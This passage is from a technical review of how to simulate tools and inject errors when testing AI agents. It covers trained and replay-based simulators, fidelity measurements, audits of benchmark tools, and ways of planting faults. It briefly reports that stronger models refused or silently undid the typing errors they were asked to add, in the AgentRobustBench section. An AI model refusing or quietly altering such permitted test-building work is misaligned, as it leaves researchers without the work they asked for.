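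### Training a simulator on real responses

A prompted model can only guess at behaviour that the documentation leaves out. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator called MirrorAPI that was trained on responses from real tools.

The team began with APIs on RapidAPI, an online marketplace. GPT-4o wrote realistic situations in which someone might use each API, then requests to fit them, because requests written directly from the documentation had been too simple. The team generated 200 calls for each available API and recorded the responses. They discarded most failed calls but kept about 10,000 that had failed because of missing or incorrect parameters, so that the simulator could learn to reject bad requests. GPT-4o then removed responses that contradicted the documentation and wrote extra examples for APIs with few records.

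The result was 95,872 pairs of requests and responses from about 7,500 APIs. GPT-4o wrote some of the responses, but the team doesn't report what share. Removing responses that contradict the documentation also gives a simulator trained on the remaining pairs fewer chances to learn how badly documented tools behave, and agents have to cope with such tools in practice.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 95,272 pairs of requests and responses to write the response to a request. For 44,440 of those pairs, the training data also included OpenAI's o1-preview's explanation of how the API probably worked. The team then compared the trained model, MirrorAPI, with prompted models. GPT-4o rated each response out of 10 for how well it fitted the documentation and the request, with the real response for reference.

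| Calls in the test | MirrorAPI | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful calls to APIs absent from training | 6.86 | 5.93 | 7.67 |
| Failed calls to APIs absent from training | 8.28 | 2.06 | 1.81 |
| Successful calls to APIs used in training | 8.63–8.76 | 3.92–4.76 | 4.11–6.11 |

On successful calls, MirrorAPI had a large advantage only for APIs it was trained on. For new APIs, o1-preview scored higher, although MirrorAPI's wording was closer to the real responses. Training is therefore most useful when the builder has records from the tools in the test.

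The prompt may partly explain the large gap on failed calls. MirrorAPI's standard prompt, like its predecessor in StableToolBench, includes an instruction to leave the error field empty. If the prompted models received the same text, they were following instructions when they reported success. GPT-4o scored 3.72 on these calls when it first reasoned about how the API works, and the prompt for that mode allows an error message when the input is faulty.

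In a second comparison, Guo and colleagues measured how simulated tools affect agents' scores. They wrote new requests for APIs that still worked, and kept 158 after removing those that were unsolvable or involved a failed tool. They ran six agents on these requests with the real tools, with MirrorAPI and with GPT-4o as the simulator. Scores with MirrorAPI were close to those with the real tools, while scores with GPT-4o were much lower. A prompted simulator can therefore make agents look less capable than they are, even if people find its responses believable. However, the comparison covers only working tools, and agents can get similar average scores with real and simulated tools but different results on individual tasks.

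A model can learn the form of a response from other requests, but it can't reliably learn the contents of a database that way, as MirrorAPI's typical mistakes show. When asked for airports matching "Yosemite, Banff, Galapagos", the real API returned an error with the message "No airports found". MirrorAPI returned an empty list and reported success, which turned an explicit error into a silent one. For the keyword "green", the real API found Bowling Green and other airports, but MirrorAPI again returned nothing. In another case, MirrorAPI returned only one animal when asked for 30.

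More training records from the right tools do help. The team trained MirrorAPI further on about 110,000 records from the StableToolBench cache, and its rating on 200 other records rose from 4.76 to 8.82. The test calls were a random sample from the same cache and may closely resemble the training calls, so the improvement could be smaller for an agent that makes different kinds of calls.

The builder of a trained simulator can also keep the exact model file for years, whereas Guo and colleagues warn that a hosted model may change even under the same version number. They trained MirrorAPI on eight graphics processors. Many research groups can afford that, but it is hard to justify for a test with only a dozen tools.

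### Replaying, adapting or refusing

A simulator can also refuse to answer when it has no suitable record. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such a simulator in *Firefly*, mainly to train agents but also to test them. Their tools run on servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. They kept 240 of about 3,000 servers, with 993 tools in total. They excluded any server that needed a user's login or remembered earlier calls, so the simulator did not have to track how earlier calls affect later responses.

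Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored the real tools, and the team recorded every call and response. It then wrote tasks whose answers were already in those records. When an agent later attempts a task, the simulator returns the recorded output if a recorded call has exactly the same input. Otherwise, a model examines the most similar records. If a recorded call means the same thing as the new one, for example if one uses a plural search term, the model can return the recorded output unchanged. If the calls differ in a minor detail, such as the file format, it can adapt the output. If they differ in meaning, it returns a tool error.

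Lu and colleagues counted the outcomes of 124,765 calls.

| Outcome | Share of calls |
|---|---|
| Recorded output after an exact match | 33.1% |
| Recorded output chosen by the model | 18.4% |
| New output written by the model | 13.8% |
| Refusal | 34.7% |

They report that, excluding refusals, 78.9% of the responses delivered to agents were byte-for-byte copies of real outputs. Of all calls, 51.5% received a real output and more than a third received an error. Only 34 of the 5,270 model-written JSON responses could not be parsed, but a correctly formatted response can still be false.

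Some tools return different outputs for the same input, as a weather service does on different days. The simulator therefore gives priority to the records that the task's reference answer came from. Otherwise, an agent could make the right call, receive a real response from another day, and fail because its answer didn't match the reference.

Refusal prevents the simulator from inventing facts, but it can penalise an agent for solving a task differently from the recorded solution. One Firefly task asks which of two websites registered its domain name first. The recorded solution uses the same tool to look up both names. An agent that looks for the dates with a different tool may receive an error, even if the real tool would have given the right answer. The agent can still try the recorded solution, but it has used extra steps and may conclude that the information is unavailable.

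Lu and colleagues argue that this rarely matters. In successful runs, about 24% of calls departed from the recorded solution, and 13.8% did so in a major way. In failed runs, 66.8% of calls were major departures. They take this as evidence that refusals mostly affect calls that were wrong anyway.

Neither result shows whether the simulator refuses valid alternatives to the recorded path. An agent can succeed after a refusal by returning to that path, so success doesn't prove that the simulator allowed an alternative. In the failed runs, a search for the wrong company and a valid search with an unrecorded tool could both count as major departures. Researchers could test this directly by sending a sample of the refused calls to the real tools and counting how many return useful information. Firefly's tools are well suited to this test because they don't depend on earlier calls.

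Refusals cause another problem in tests of error handling because the agent receives an error that the builder did not inject. If the agent then retries or gives up, the scoring rule may count this as a reaction to the planned fault. The log should therefore record whether each error was an injected fault, an invalid call or a missing record. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a test of how efficiently agents use tools, has a separate signal for a missing record in replay mode. Builders can exclude the affected runs from the main score, or add the missing responses and run every agent again.

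### A decision procedure

The choice is easier to make for each tool, or for each group of connected tools, than for a whole test.

1. **Find out whether any call changes stored data.** If one does, use a test account on the real service or a program with a database, and reset it before every run. Language models are weak at keeping track of state. A cache that searches only by tool and arguments also fails here, because it would return the same inbox before and after the agent deletes a message. Replay is still safe in a frozen item, where the calls and their order are fixed.

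2. **For a read-only tool, collect records if possible.** Run several different agents on the tasks with the real tool and save every response. Replay exact matches, and let code reject invalid calls. A model can handle differences in wording or format, but a call that asks for different facts should go to the real tool while the test is still under construction.

3. **If the tool is unavailable, look at what the task needs from it.** A prompted model is adequate when only the form of the response matters, as in a frozen item about a misspelled parameter. It is a poor choice when the final answer depends on facts that the model would have to invent. Training a simulator is worth considering when the test covers hundreds of tools with existing records.

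4. **Decide how long the scores must remain comparable.** Live calls are acceptable for comparing two agents on the same afternoon, especially if their runs alternate. A public test that will compare agents over several years needs stored responses and a fixed rule for calls without a record.

The fourth step also applies to simulated responses. A builder should store each one when the simulator first writes it, because otherwise two agents could make the same call and receive different facts. Bai and colleagues describe their test environment as deterministic, but the model that answers unmatched calls runs at a setting that makes its output vary, so the environment is repeatable only if the software saves those answers. Storing responses also lets a reviewer read exactly what an agent received and trace a disputed score to a bad response.

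Each stored response needs a label stating whether it is real, adapted or invented. The record should also include the date, the tool's documentation, the simulator model and its settings, the prompt, and any real examples the model received. If the tool has state, the record must also identify the state before the call. With these details, a builder who discovers a faulty prompt can find every response it affected and keep the rest.

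The whole collection needs a version number. *Convomem Benchmark* (2025), which tests memory in conversations, keeps versioned sets of generated test cases and automatically stops using cached ones when the generator changes. A tool-use test can do the same when its simulator changes, while keeping the old responses so that others can reproduce earlier scores. If a correction changes what an agent would have read, the agent might have acted differently, so the builder has to rerun the affected tasks instead of just rescoring the saved runs, and publish the scores under the new version.

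## Testing whether a simulator behaves like the real tool

Storing a simulated response makes it repeatable but not correct, so a builder still has to measure the simulator's fidelity, which is how closely its responses and state changes match those of the real tool. A simulator artefact is a feature of a test that comes from the simulating model and would not appear with the real tool.

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) compared seven simulating models with working programs. The examples below come from that paper, except for the false success example, which comes from *SynthTools*.

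| Artefact | Example |
|---|---|
| Invented record | A call requests an analysis of one stock, Toyota. The simulator reports two stocks and stores a full set of figures for Sony. |
| Contradiction between calls | The stored data list a task as in progress, as an agent looking it up would see. The simulator then refuses to complete the task because it is "already completed". |
| Forgotten state change | The simulator confirms the return of some equipment but never adds the entry to the log. |
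| Success for an invalid call | An agent looks up the regulation `INVALID-REG-999`. The status is PASS, and the returned data contain the words "Invalid regulation ID". |
| Error for a valid call | An agent submits three wildlife sightings. The simulator rejects them with messages such as "Invalid latitude: 38.75", which is a perfectly good latitude. |
| Wrong format | The real tool returns an object with a `success` field and an `error` field. The simulator returns only the text "Security not found". |

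Some of these are easy to see in a log, but if the simulator fails to preserve a state change, the response doesn't show it. The five tests below differ mainly in their standard of correctness, and that determines which artefacts they can detect.

### Comparing the simulator with a working program

The most direct test compares the simulator's results with those of a program that does the tool's job, given the same call in the same state. Liu and colleagues started from 191 environments that run on Python code, such as a fund manager's records and a phone log-in system. They ran GPT-4o-mini as an agent in these environments and recorded the state before and after every call. From 167 of the environments, they chose 400 calls, of which 100 leave the state unchanged and 300 change it.

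Each simulating model received the call, the complete stored state and the tool's source code. It wrote a response and a list of changes to the state, and the scoring software applied those changes to the old state. Every call then received two scores:

- **Feedback Match** is 1 if the predicted response is exactly the program's response, and 0 otherwise.
- **Config Match** is 1 if the predicted new state (the "configuration") equals the program's new state in every field, and 0 otherwise.

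The seven models predicted the state correctly for 99 to 100% of the calls that should have left it unchanged, but for only 10 to 23% of the calls that should have changed it. The high score is weak evidence of accuracy, because a simulator that never changed anything would score 100% on the first group. Several models returned an empty list of changes for calls that should have altered many fields.

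The team also built a larger set with 100 calls for each number of changes from 0 to 12. The table gives the range across the seven models.

| Changes the call should make | Exactly the right response | Exactly the right state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57–69% | 98–100% |
| 1 | 27–95% | 53–81% |
| 2 | 33–93% | 22–39% |
| 3 | 24–100% | 0–30% |
| 4 | 27–89% | 11–19% |
| 5 | 27–87% | 1–6% |
| 6 | 8–82% | 3–9% |
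| 7 | 11–89% | 6–24% |
| 8–12 | 0–75% | 0–10% |

Accuracy recovers slightly at seven changes. In the original set, most of the many-change calls that models got right repeated one simple change, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar. Calls that require several different changes are harder. For example, verifying a one-time password requires updating the verification flag, the time, the number of attempts, the password's used status and the session.

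When a simulator predicts the wrong state, its response text is often still correct. In the larger set, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the correct response to all 100 calls with three changes but predicted the correct state for none. In the original set, Liu and colleagues report that for four models, 50 to 64% of failed state predictions with three or more changes had a perfect response text. Their breakdown by number of changes implies higher figures for two of the four models, at least 69% for GPT-5.4 and 75% for GLM-5. Neither the agent nor a person reading the log would notice the error until a later call needed the missing data.

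Config Match is a strict measure, however. One wrong field out of five makes the whole prediction fail, even if no later call reads that field. In the password example, Qwen3.5 identified all five changes but scored zero because it wrote a verification time 34 seconds later than the program's clock, which no model could have known exactly. Clock values and other details that exist only at run time appear in 23 to 28% of the failures on calls with three or more changes, in the six models for which the team counted them. For GPT-5.4, that is about 57 of 202 failures. If all 57 predictions were otherwise correct, its success rate on those calls would rise from 19% to 42%, so these details account for at most part of its failures. A builder can avoid clock mismatches by giving the program and the simulator the same fixed time, or by leaving such fields out of the comparison.

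Feedback Match has a similar weakness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched only 12% of responses to state-changing calls, largely because it left out the object around the message, which ordinary code could have added.

The original set has only 20 calls that the tool should reject, and as few as four for a given number of changes. The larger set supports the main finding. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the 95% interval is 72 to 88% at one change and about 2 to 10% at five.

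The main results also come from models answering without reasoning. When Liu and colleagues repeated the 400 calls with reasoning switched on, in an appendix, accuracy on state-changing calls was 19 to 25%. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 10% to 19%, while the other models barely changed. Training helped a little more. A small model trained on 6,230 examples reached 45% over all 400 calls, against 42% for the best untrained model, but like the others it was close to zero at five changes. Newer models may do better, and a builder can run the same comparison on the model that will be the simulator.

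The test was too easy in one respect, because it gave the model the tool's source code and complete state. Anyone who has both can run the tool itself, whereas a simulator usually has to work from documentation and often an incomplete history. The test also restarts from the correct state every time, so it can't detect contradictions that develop over several calls. It is most useful for a builder who writes programs for a few representative tools and wants to know whether a model could simulate the rest.

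### Letting a model judge stress calls

Most simulated tools have no real program to compare the simulator with. The tools in *SynthTools* exist only as documentation, so the team used a language model as the judge. They generated four kinds of test call: malformed calls, calls that break a documented rule, valid calls with new input, and valid calls whose correct response is already in the task's stored data. Software can check the responses to the last kind. For the other three, the judge reads the documentation, the call and the simulator's response, and gives a verdict with reasons.

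With eight to ten such calls per tool, the judge accepted 86% of the responses. The share was 96% for malformed calls, 84% for calls that break a rule and 82.5% for valid calls. It was highest for malformed calls because ordinary code checks the tool's name, the required parameters and their types before the call reaches the model. Another table in the paper gives 94% overall. The paper's count of errors per tool (57% of tools had none and 32% had one) is consistent with 94% but not with 86%. The two figures may describe different sets of responses, and the lower one is safer for planning.

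Errors returned for valid calls made up 58% of the simulator's mistakes. Another 32% had the right status but faulty content, and 10% were successes returned for invalid calls. The team considers this pattern favourable because its software can retry a rejected call, whereas a false success would enter the data unnoticed. The pattern is unfavourable for a test of error handling, because the agent receives errors that the builder never planned, as it does when Firefly's simulator refuses a call.

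The judge was right in 680 of 698 cases, or 97%, but most of those cases barely test whether it can find mistakes. In 498 of them, the correct response was already known and the simulator had answered about 98% correctly. A judge that approved everything would therefore have scored about 98%, slightly more than the real judge's 97% on the same cases. The other 200 cases, which people checked by hand, are a better test because they include deliberately mismatched calls and responses. The judge made only three mistakes on them. It can recognise, for instance, that a tool should have rejected a report whose start date is later than its end date.

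Planted mismatches may be easier to notice than a simulator's natural mistakes. The judge also checks one call at a time, so it misses contradictions between calls, and it can't detect errors in behaviour that the documentation omits. The team ran its generation on a single model, gpt-oss-120b. If the judge was the same model, it may misread a vague sentence the same way the simulator does.

Vague documentation was the main cause of mistakes on valid calls, so the team filtered out the tools concerned, reducing the collection from 85,447 tools to 73,883. The remaining tools are easier to simulate, but they are also better documented than many that agents will use in practice.

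The team also ran its simulator against 20 code-based tools from the ACEBench benchmark, and 151 of 161 responses agreed. This 94% isn't directly comparable with the 10 to 23% in EnvSimBench because the two comparisons measure different things. In one ACEBench example, the program reports a successful cabin change and a payment of 1,800. The simulator reports an upgrade to business class and a charge of 1,800 yuan, which counts as agreement. EnvSimBench would have required identical wording for one score and an identical stored reservation for the other. A simulator can therefore be adequate for a frozen item but unusable in a live test with many changes to stored data.

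### Checking whether verdicts on agents change

Small inaccuracies in a simulator may be tolerable if the same runs pass and fail as with the real tool. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this for a simulator that lets agents rehearse tool calls before making them for real. The simulator keeps a short written summary of the task's state and updates it after each call.

One study took GPT-4o's solutions to multi-turn BFCL tasks and used the benchmark's own scoring code to separate successes from failures. A judge model then assessed the same solutions under two conditions.

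| Responses the judge read | Successful solutions accepted (true positive rate) | Failed solutions rejected (true negative rate) |
|---|---|---|
| From the benchmark's tools | 96.7% | 87.5% |
| From simulated tools | 91.3% | 87.5% |

Suppose that 60 of 100 solutions actually succeed. With the benchmark's tools, the judge would pass about 63 solutions and misjudge about 7 of the 100. With simulated tools, it would pass about 60 and misjudge about 10. The average score would be closer to the truth even though more verdicts were wrong, because the wrong passes and wrong fails would almost cancel out.

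The table in the paper gives no sample size. A rate of 87.5% could mean 7 failures out of 8 or 70 out of 80, so the unchanged rate is weak evidence that the simulator never hides a failure. The agent's calls were also the same in both conditions, so the comparison doesn't show how the agent would have reacted to a different response. To find out, a builder can run the agent live several times on each task with the real tools and with the simulated ones, then count the tasks on which the verdict changes. The repeated runs show how often verdicts change even when the tools stay the same.

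Zhang and colleagues measured false successes more directly, on single-call tasks. Their rule-based code caught every syntactic error and rejected no correct calls. But the helper models caught only 63 to 71% of arguments with the right type and the wrong meaning, such as "Apple Inc." where a tool expects the stock symbol AAPL. About a third of such calls would therefore receive a believable response. In a test item about wrong parameter values, a silent error could then replace the error message the builder expected.

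They also warn against simulating tools that depend on a hidden database. For airline and retail tasks from the benchmark τ²-bench, they ran the read-only tools on the benchmark's real data and simulated only the tools that make changes. This prevents the simulator from inventing flights and customers. Anyone who copies this setup has to make sure that later reads include the simulated changes, because the real database will still contain a booking the agent has just cancelled.

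### Replaying real calls from the same state

If the real tool is available for a short time, a builder can record calls to it and later give the same calls to the simulator. To compare the two fairly, the builder also needs to give the simulator the state the real tool was in at each call. Otherwise the simulator might reject a calendar event only because it has no record of the calendar.

In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested simulators of 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app for messaging and calendars. They used 50 recorded calls, half of which had succeeded on the real service. They reconstructed the state just before each call and loaded it into the simulator. A judge model then decided whether the real and simulated responses agreed on success or failure. The judge read the whole response, since real services sometimes report success in one field and put an error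 code in another.

| Simulator built from | Valid calls accepted | Invalid calls rejected | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation only | 12 of 25 | 17 of 25 | 58% |
| Recorded real calls | 23 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 94% |

The documentation-only simulator scored little better than chance, with a 95% interval of about 44 to 71% over 50 calls. It rejected more than half of the valid calls, often because it had invented a constraint. SynthTools found a milder form of the same tendency, perhaps because its tools have no undocumented behaviour, whereas Lark enforces rules that its documentation leaves out.

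The better simulator runs Python code instead of having a model write responses during the test. Wang and colleagues collected valid calls, had a model alter them to provoke errors, and sent both the valid and the altered calls to the real service. A model then used the results to write code that imitates each tool. The 94% therefore supports recording real behaviour and turning it into code, but it doesn't show that a prompted model would do as well with the same records. The figure would also be too high if any of the 50 test calls had been among the records used to write the code, so a builder should set the test calls aside first.

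Unlike the SynthTools judge, replay can detect undocumented rules. But a simulator could match the real tool on success or failure and still return the wrong meeting, so Wang and colleagues also compared the wording of the responses. On one measure of text similarity from 0 to 1, the documentation-only simulator scored 0.21 and the code scored 0.74. For a tool with state, it is better still to replay short sequences of calls that change something and then read it back. The reconstruction takes the most work, because a mistake in it makes a good simulator look wrong.

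### Checking each tool against its documentation

An agent usually knows a tool only through its documentation and responses, so a mismatch between the documentation and the tool's behaviour can mislead the agent. Audits of task texts and graders usually don't check for such mismatches. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) audits 34 state-changing tools in four published benchmarks by turning their documentation into checks that software can run.

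An executable contract is the set of checks for one tool. According to its documentation, `refuel_data`, a tool from a simulated phone company, can add extra data only to active phone lines. To test this, the checking software set up a fresh environment, saved the state, called the tool for a suspended line and saved the state again. The call should have failed, but the tool added 40 GB and billed the customer $80 because a programmer had disabled the code that checks the phone line's status.

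The audit divides defects into six classes. All the audited tools are ordinary code, but most checks also work on a model simulator, as the last column shows.

| Defect class | What goes wrong | Check for a model simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom effect | The tool reports success, but the documented change is missing | Read the record back after every write |
| Unenforced precondition | The tool accepts a call that the documentation rules out | Break each documented rule in turn |
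| Ignored argument | An argument that should matter makes no difference to the state | Change one argument at a time and read the result back |
| Partial effect | The tool makes some of the documented changes and omits others | Read back every item that should have changed |
| Invariant break | Permitted calls lead to an impossible state, such as negative stock | Run long sequences and check the totals with code |
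| Reset leak | Data from one run remain after a reset | Start a new run and look for the old records |

Reading the source code was the most productive method in the audit. People found seven of the eight confirmed problems that way, and an automatic scan of the code found the eighth. This method can't be used on a model simulator, which has only a prompt to read. Reading the prompt is still worthwhile, because a reader can spot contradictory instructions, like those in CriticTool's simulator prompt, without running anything.

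The checks that make calls need two changes. First, the simulator must keep its state where software can inspect it, or the builder must read the state through other calls, for example by sending an email and then listing the sent messages. Second, the builder must repeat every check, because a model may enforce a rule nine times and fail to enforce it the tenth. Repeats are especially important when checking whether the simulator ignores an argument. If its output varies between identical calls, two different values of the argument may lead to different states even if the argument has no effect. The builder therefore first has to measure how much the state varies when the call stays the same.

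Passing these checks does not prove that a tool is correct. Bellibatlu and colleagues planted 51 defects in real benchmark tools, and their software detected 11. In most of the misses, a check covered the defect but no test call revealed it. None of the software's 25 flags on planted defects were false alarms, but it also flagged two of five harmless cases designed to look like defects.

No simulated environment copies everything, so the audit also had to distinguish defects from deliberate simplifications. It counts a simplification as harmless if and only if the interface discloses it to the agent, and a comment in the code is not enough. For example, one airline tool cancels reservations without releasing the seats, and the code only writes "Seats release not implemented!!!" to a log that agents don't read.

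The clearest case is MedAgentBench, a test of agents that work with a simulated electronic health record. When an agent sends a change to a record, the software checks the format of the request and returns a message that it "executed successfully", but never changes the record. The designers explained this choice in their paper, according to Bellibatlu and colleagues, but the agent isn't told. The scoring code also relies on the success message. Of the 150 tasks that require a change, 60 are scored from the transcript alone. For the other 90, the code also checks live data but still judges the change from the transcript. The published success rates for these tasks, which range from 0 to 71% across 12 models, therefore measure whether agents sent the right request, not whether they updated a record.

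That may be an acceptable measure of writing requests. It is much less suitable for testing how agents check their work, because a careful agent that rereads the record will find its change missing. It may then sensibly send the request again or report a failure. For such a test, it is better to make the write happen than to tell agents in the prompt that writes have no effect, which gives them a reason not to check.

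Code written by people can have these faults too. In AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent security, at least 5 of the 25 state-changing tools behave differently from their documentation. One marks a calendar event as cancelled but keeps showing it, when according to the documentation the event should disappear. Someone who tests a simulator against such a program could penalise the simulator for following the documentation.

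In a test of error handling, some violations are intentional. For example, the airline tool in SSCBench has a planned phantom effect. The checks should therefore run once before the builder injects the error, when they should find no violations, and once afterwards, when they should find only the planned one.

### From single calls to whole runs

Even a low error rate per call can affect many runs, because errors accumulate over a run's calls. SynthTools checked 698 responses from its simulator and found 97% correct overall, although most of those calls had their answers in the stored data. If each of a run's *n* calls has an independent probability *p* of a correct response, the chance that the whole run is free of simulator error is *pⁿ*. For 20 calls at 97%, this is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, so nearly half of the runs would contain at least one simulator error.

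| Correct responses per call | Error-free runs of 5 calls | Error-free runs of 10 calls | Error-free runs of 20 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 47% | 22% | 5% |
| 94% | 73% | 54% | 29% |
| 97% | 86% | 74% | 54% |
| 99.5% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

Errors are rarely independent. In SynthTools, about 10% of the tools had two or more faulty responses, while most had none. When errors cluster like this, more runs are error-free than the formula predicts, but runs that use the error-prone tools are much worse. A wrong state can also cause errors in later calls. Zhang and colleagues note that their multi-turn tests limit this accumulation by running the real tools at the end of each turn, which restores the correct state. A builder can also limit it by keeping the state in a database and letting the model write only the text of the response.

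Many simulator errors will not affect the outcome of a run, so per-call accuracy should cover only the details that later calls or the scoring rule depend on. For 90% of 20-call runs to have no errors in those details, the simulator must get them right on about 99.5% of calls. To show that with 95% confidence, a builder would need roughly 600 independently checked calls with no errors.

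## Writing and placing the errors

Once the simulator's accidental errors are rare enough, the builder can add deliberate ones. For each error, the builder has to decide whose mistake it is, who writes it, whether the agent can recover, and how the agent learns that something went wrong.

### Whose error it is

Suppose an agent has to book Ana Ruiz on flight HV512 on 14 December. It calls `book_flight` with the correct flight, date and name. A test builder can inject an error into this step in four ways.

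| Kind of error | What the agent reads | What the airline has stored | What would reveal the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The builder alters the agent's call to 15 December | Booked, HV512, 15 December | A seat on the wrong day | Comparing the response with the user's request |
| The tool returns a failure message | "Error: request timed out after 30s" | Usually no booking | The message itself |
| The tool silently returns wrong data | Booked, 14 December, departs 17:40 | The right booking, departing at 07:40 | Looking up the flight |
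| The tool reports success without acting | Booked, 14 December | No booking | Looking up the reservation |

Of these errors, only the altered call makes the agent appear responsible for the mistake. The false success, as in SSCBench's airline tool, is the hardest to simulate because a later lookup must show no reservation, and a model that can see its own earlier confirmation may well invent one.

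When a booking call fails because the connection dropped, the airline might already have stored the booking. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) points out that a timeout alone doesn't show that the operation failed. *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) rules this case out by never running a call that returns an explicit error, which it describes as a simplifying assumption. Under that rule, retrying is always safe, so an agent that first checks for an existing booking, as a careful person would, makes an extra call for no benefit.

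Bench2Robust has six explicit failures (timeout, rate limit, server error, refused credentials, unreadable response and changed data format) and three silent failures (missing, outdated and incorrect values). In the silent failures, the call runs normally and only the response is changed, so the set includes no false success, where a tool reports success for an action it didn't carry out. Chen and colleagues also compared which failures ten benchmarks cover, and found timeouts in eight but outdated values only in their own.

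### Who writes the error

With a fixed rule, the builder controls exactly what changes and can repeat the change for every agent. Chen and colleagues, for example, create silent errors by emptying important fields, setting an order's status back from "delivered" to "pending", or changing values by 10 to 25%. But rules produce a narrow range of errors, and some have no effect on certain responses. For example, Kaynar and colleagues' truncation rule doesn't change a response with only one row.

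A language model can fit the error to the response, for example by choosing a departure time that makes sense for the route. During training, *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to disturb tool results with failures, truncated output, misleading content and irrelevant detail. But the model may write a different error from the one the builder requested. *Aegis* (2025) has a model plant errors in successful trajectories and uses the requested errors as labels. If a run then fails, its earlier success is good evidence that the planted change caused the failure, but it doesn't prove that the change belongs to the requested category. CriticTool's generator has the same weakness.

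Capable models can also be bad at adding errors on purpose. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 mini for most of its model-written changes but the older GPT-4o mini for typing errors, because stronger models tended to correct these errors silently or refuse to add them. GPT-5.4 then rated about 50 examples of each of four types of model-written change on how well they preserved the original meaning. The average ratings ranged from 4.72 to 5.00 out of 5, and no example scored below 3.

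In one low-scoring example, the model misspelled names as "Jonh" and "Dr. Smmith", although the prompt for typing errors forbade changes to proper nouns. If the reference answer keeps the correct spelling, an agent that copies the user's text will fail. In another low-scoring example, the model changed the documentation's "standard deviation" to "variance measure", which is a different quantity. The ratings did not cover a fifth model-written change, which adds similar but unsuitable tools to the list. If one of those tools can do the job after all, the reference answer is too narrow.

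The two methods work well together. A rule can determine the step, the category and the field, leaving the model to supply only the false value. Code can then confirm that nothing else changed and that the new value has the intended type.

### Basing errors on observed failures

Builders who want realistic agent errors can start from mistakes that models have actually made. *TOOLSCAN* (Kokane, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), an early catalogue, sorted mistakes on 150 requests into seven patterns. The table gives scores for four of the models it tested, where 1.00 means the model never made that mistake.

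| Pattern | What the model does | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Mixtral 8x22B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient calls | Stops before completing the task | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Wrong argument value | Searches for workplace jokes when the user wants food jokes | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Wrong argument name | Writes `releasestart` for `startyear` | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Wrong argument type | Passes the text "True" where the tool expects a true-or-false value | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
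| Repeated calls | Makes exactly the same call again | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| Wrong function name | Calls a tool that isn't on the list | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Invalid format | Writes a call that the software cannot read | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

These models are old, but their differences still matter for test design. GPT-4o's most common problem was stopping early, and Llama 3 8B's was repeating itself. A mix of errors copied from one model may therefore be unrealistic for another. A builder also can't plant every pattern by editing a single call, because repetition needs at least two steps and an early stop means ending the trajectory before the work is done.

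The same error can also have different category names in different catalogues. ToolScan classifies a missing required argument as a value error, while CriticTool classifies it as a parameter key error, so anyone who merges items from both has to relabel them.

In *CORRECT* (2025), people first annotate a small set of failed trajectories. Software then pairs each successful trajectory with the most similar failed one, which serves as the pattern for a new error. For example, a failed hotel booking is a better guide to a believable flight-booking error than three examples reused for every task.

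Zhou and colleagues tied each of AgentRobustBench's 22 types of disturbance, which arise outside the agent, to a problem report on GitHub or a published study. They checked that every report still existed and matched its disturbance, and replaced two that failed. One of the two had been cited for the effect of rewording tool descriptions but was about a bug in scoring code and missing documentation. The team acknowledged that four types have only indirect support.

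A problem report shows that a failure happened, but not how often. The injected version can also differ from the reported one. AgentRobustBench's timeout error is based on a report of agents that hang indefinitely because the software sets no time limit. Its credentials error is based on a report of a silent failure, and its unreadable-response error on a report of software silently dropping the tool call. In all three cases, AgentRobustBench instead gives the agent a clear sentence explaining what went wrong, which is probably easier to handle. Builders who base errors on problem reports should copy what the agent would have seen, as well as the cause.

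### Whether the agent can recover

The same error message can call for different actions, depending on what still works. The simplest design makes calls fail at random, regardless of what still works. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) used this design on tasks where an agent fills gaps in a course timetable. It rejected each tool call with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.3 and tested one model, Qwen3.5-122B. The model's scores fell noticeably at 0.1 and further at 0.3, especially on timetables with many gaps and many misleading options. The paper reports these results only as heatmaps, without an overall effect size.

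Random rejection mainly tests persistence, since repeating the call will eventually work. At a rejection rate of 0.3, a call needs about 1.4 attempts on average (1/(1 − 0.3)). The model used about 156 of a maximum 600 steps per task in the main experiments, so it had enough steps for the extra attempts. The lower scores therefore suggest that it often failed to retry or lost track of its work. Scores may also have fallen because AgentCE-Bench limits some queries. If rejected calls count towards those limits, even an agent that always retries could run out of queries.

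Chen and colleagues object that random failures mix skill with luck. An agent that retries everything looks good when the failures happen to clear, and a sensible retry earns nothing when they don't. Bench2Robust therefore fixes in advance what is recoverable:

1. Before the run, the software assigns one of three scenarios. It blocks no tools, blocks one of several tools that can do the same job, or blocks every path that could complete the task.
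2. Whenever the agent calls a blocked tool, the software returns a failure message and doesn't run the call. The block lasts for the whole run.
3. For any other call, the software checks two limits: five random failures per run, and two in a row on the same tool. If the run has reached either limit, the call runs normally.
4. Otherwise, the software draws an outcome at random. The call runs normally with probability 0.60, returns an explicit error without running with probability 0.26, or runs but returns corrupted data with probability 0.14.

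| Scenario | In the flight example | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Original path open | `book_flight` may time out, but never more than twice in a row | Repeat the call |
| One tool blocked | `book_flight` never works, but a tool that books by route does | Switch to the other tool |
| All paths blocked | No booking tool works | Stop and tell the user, or hand over to a person |

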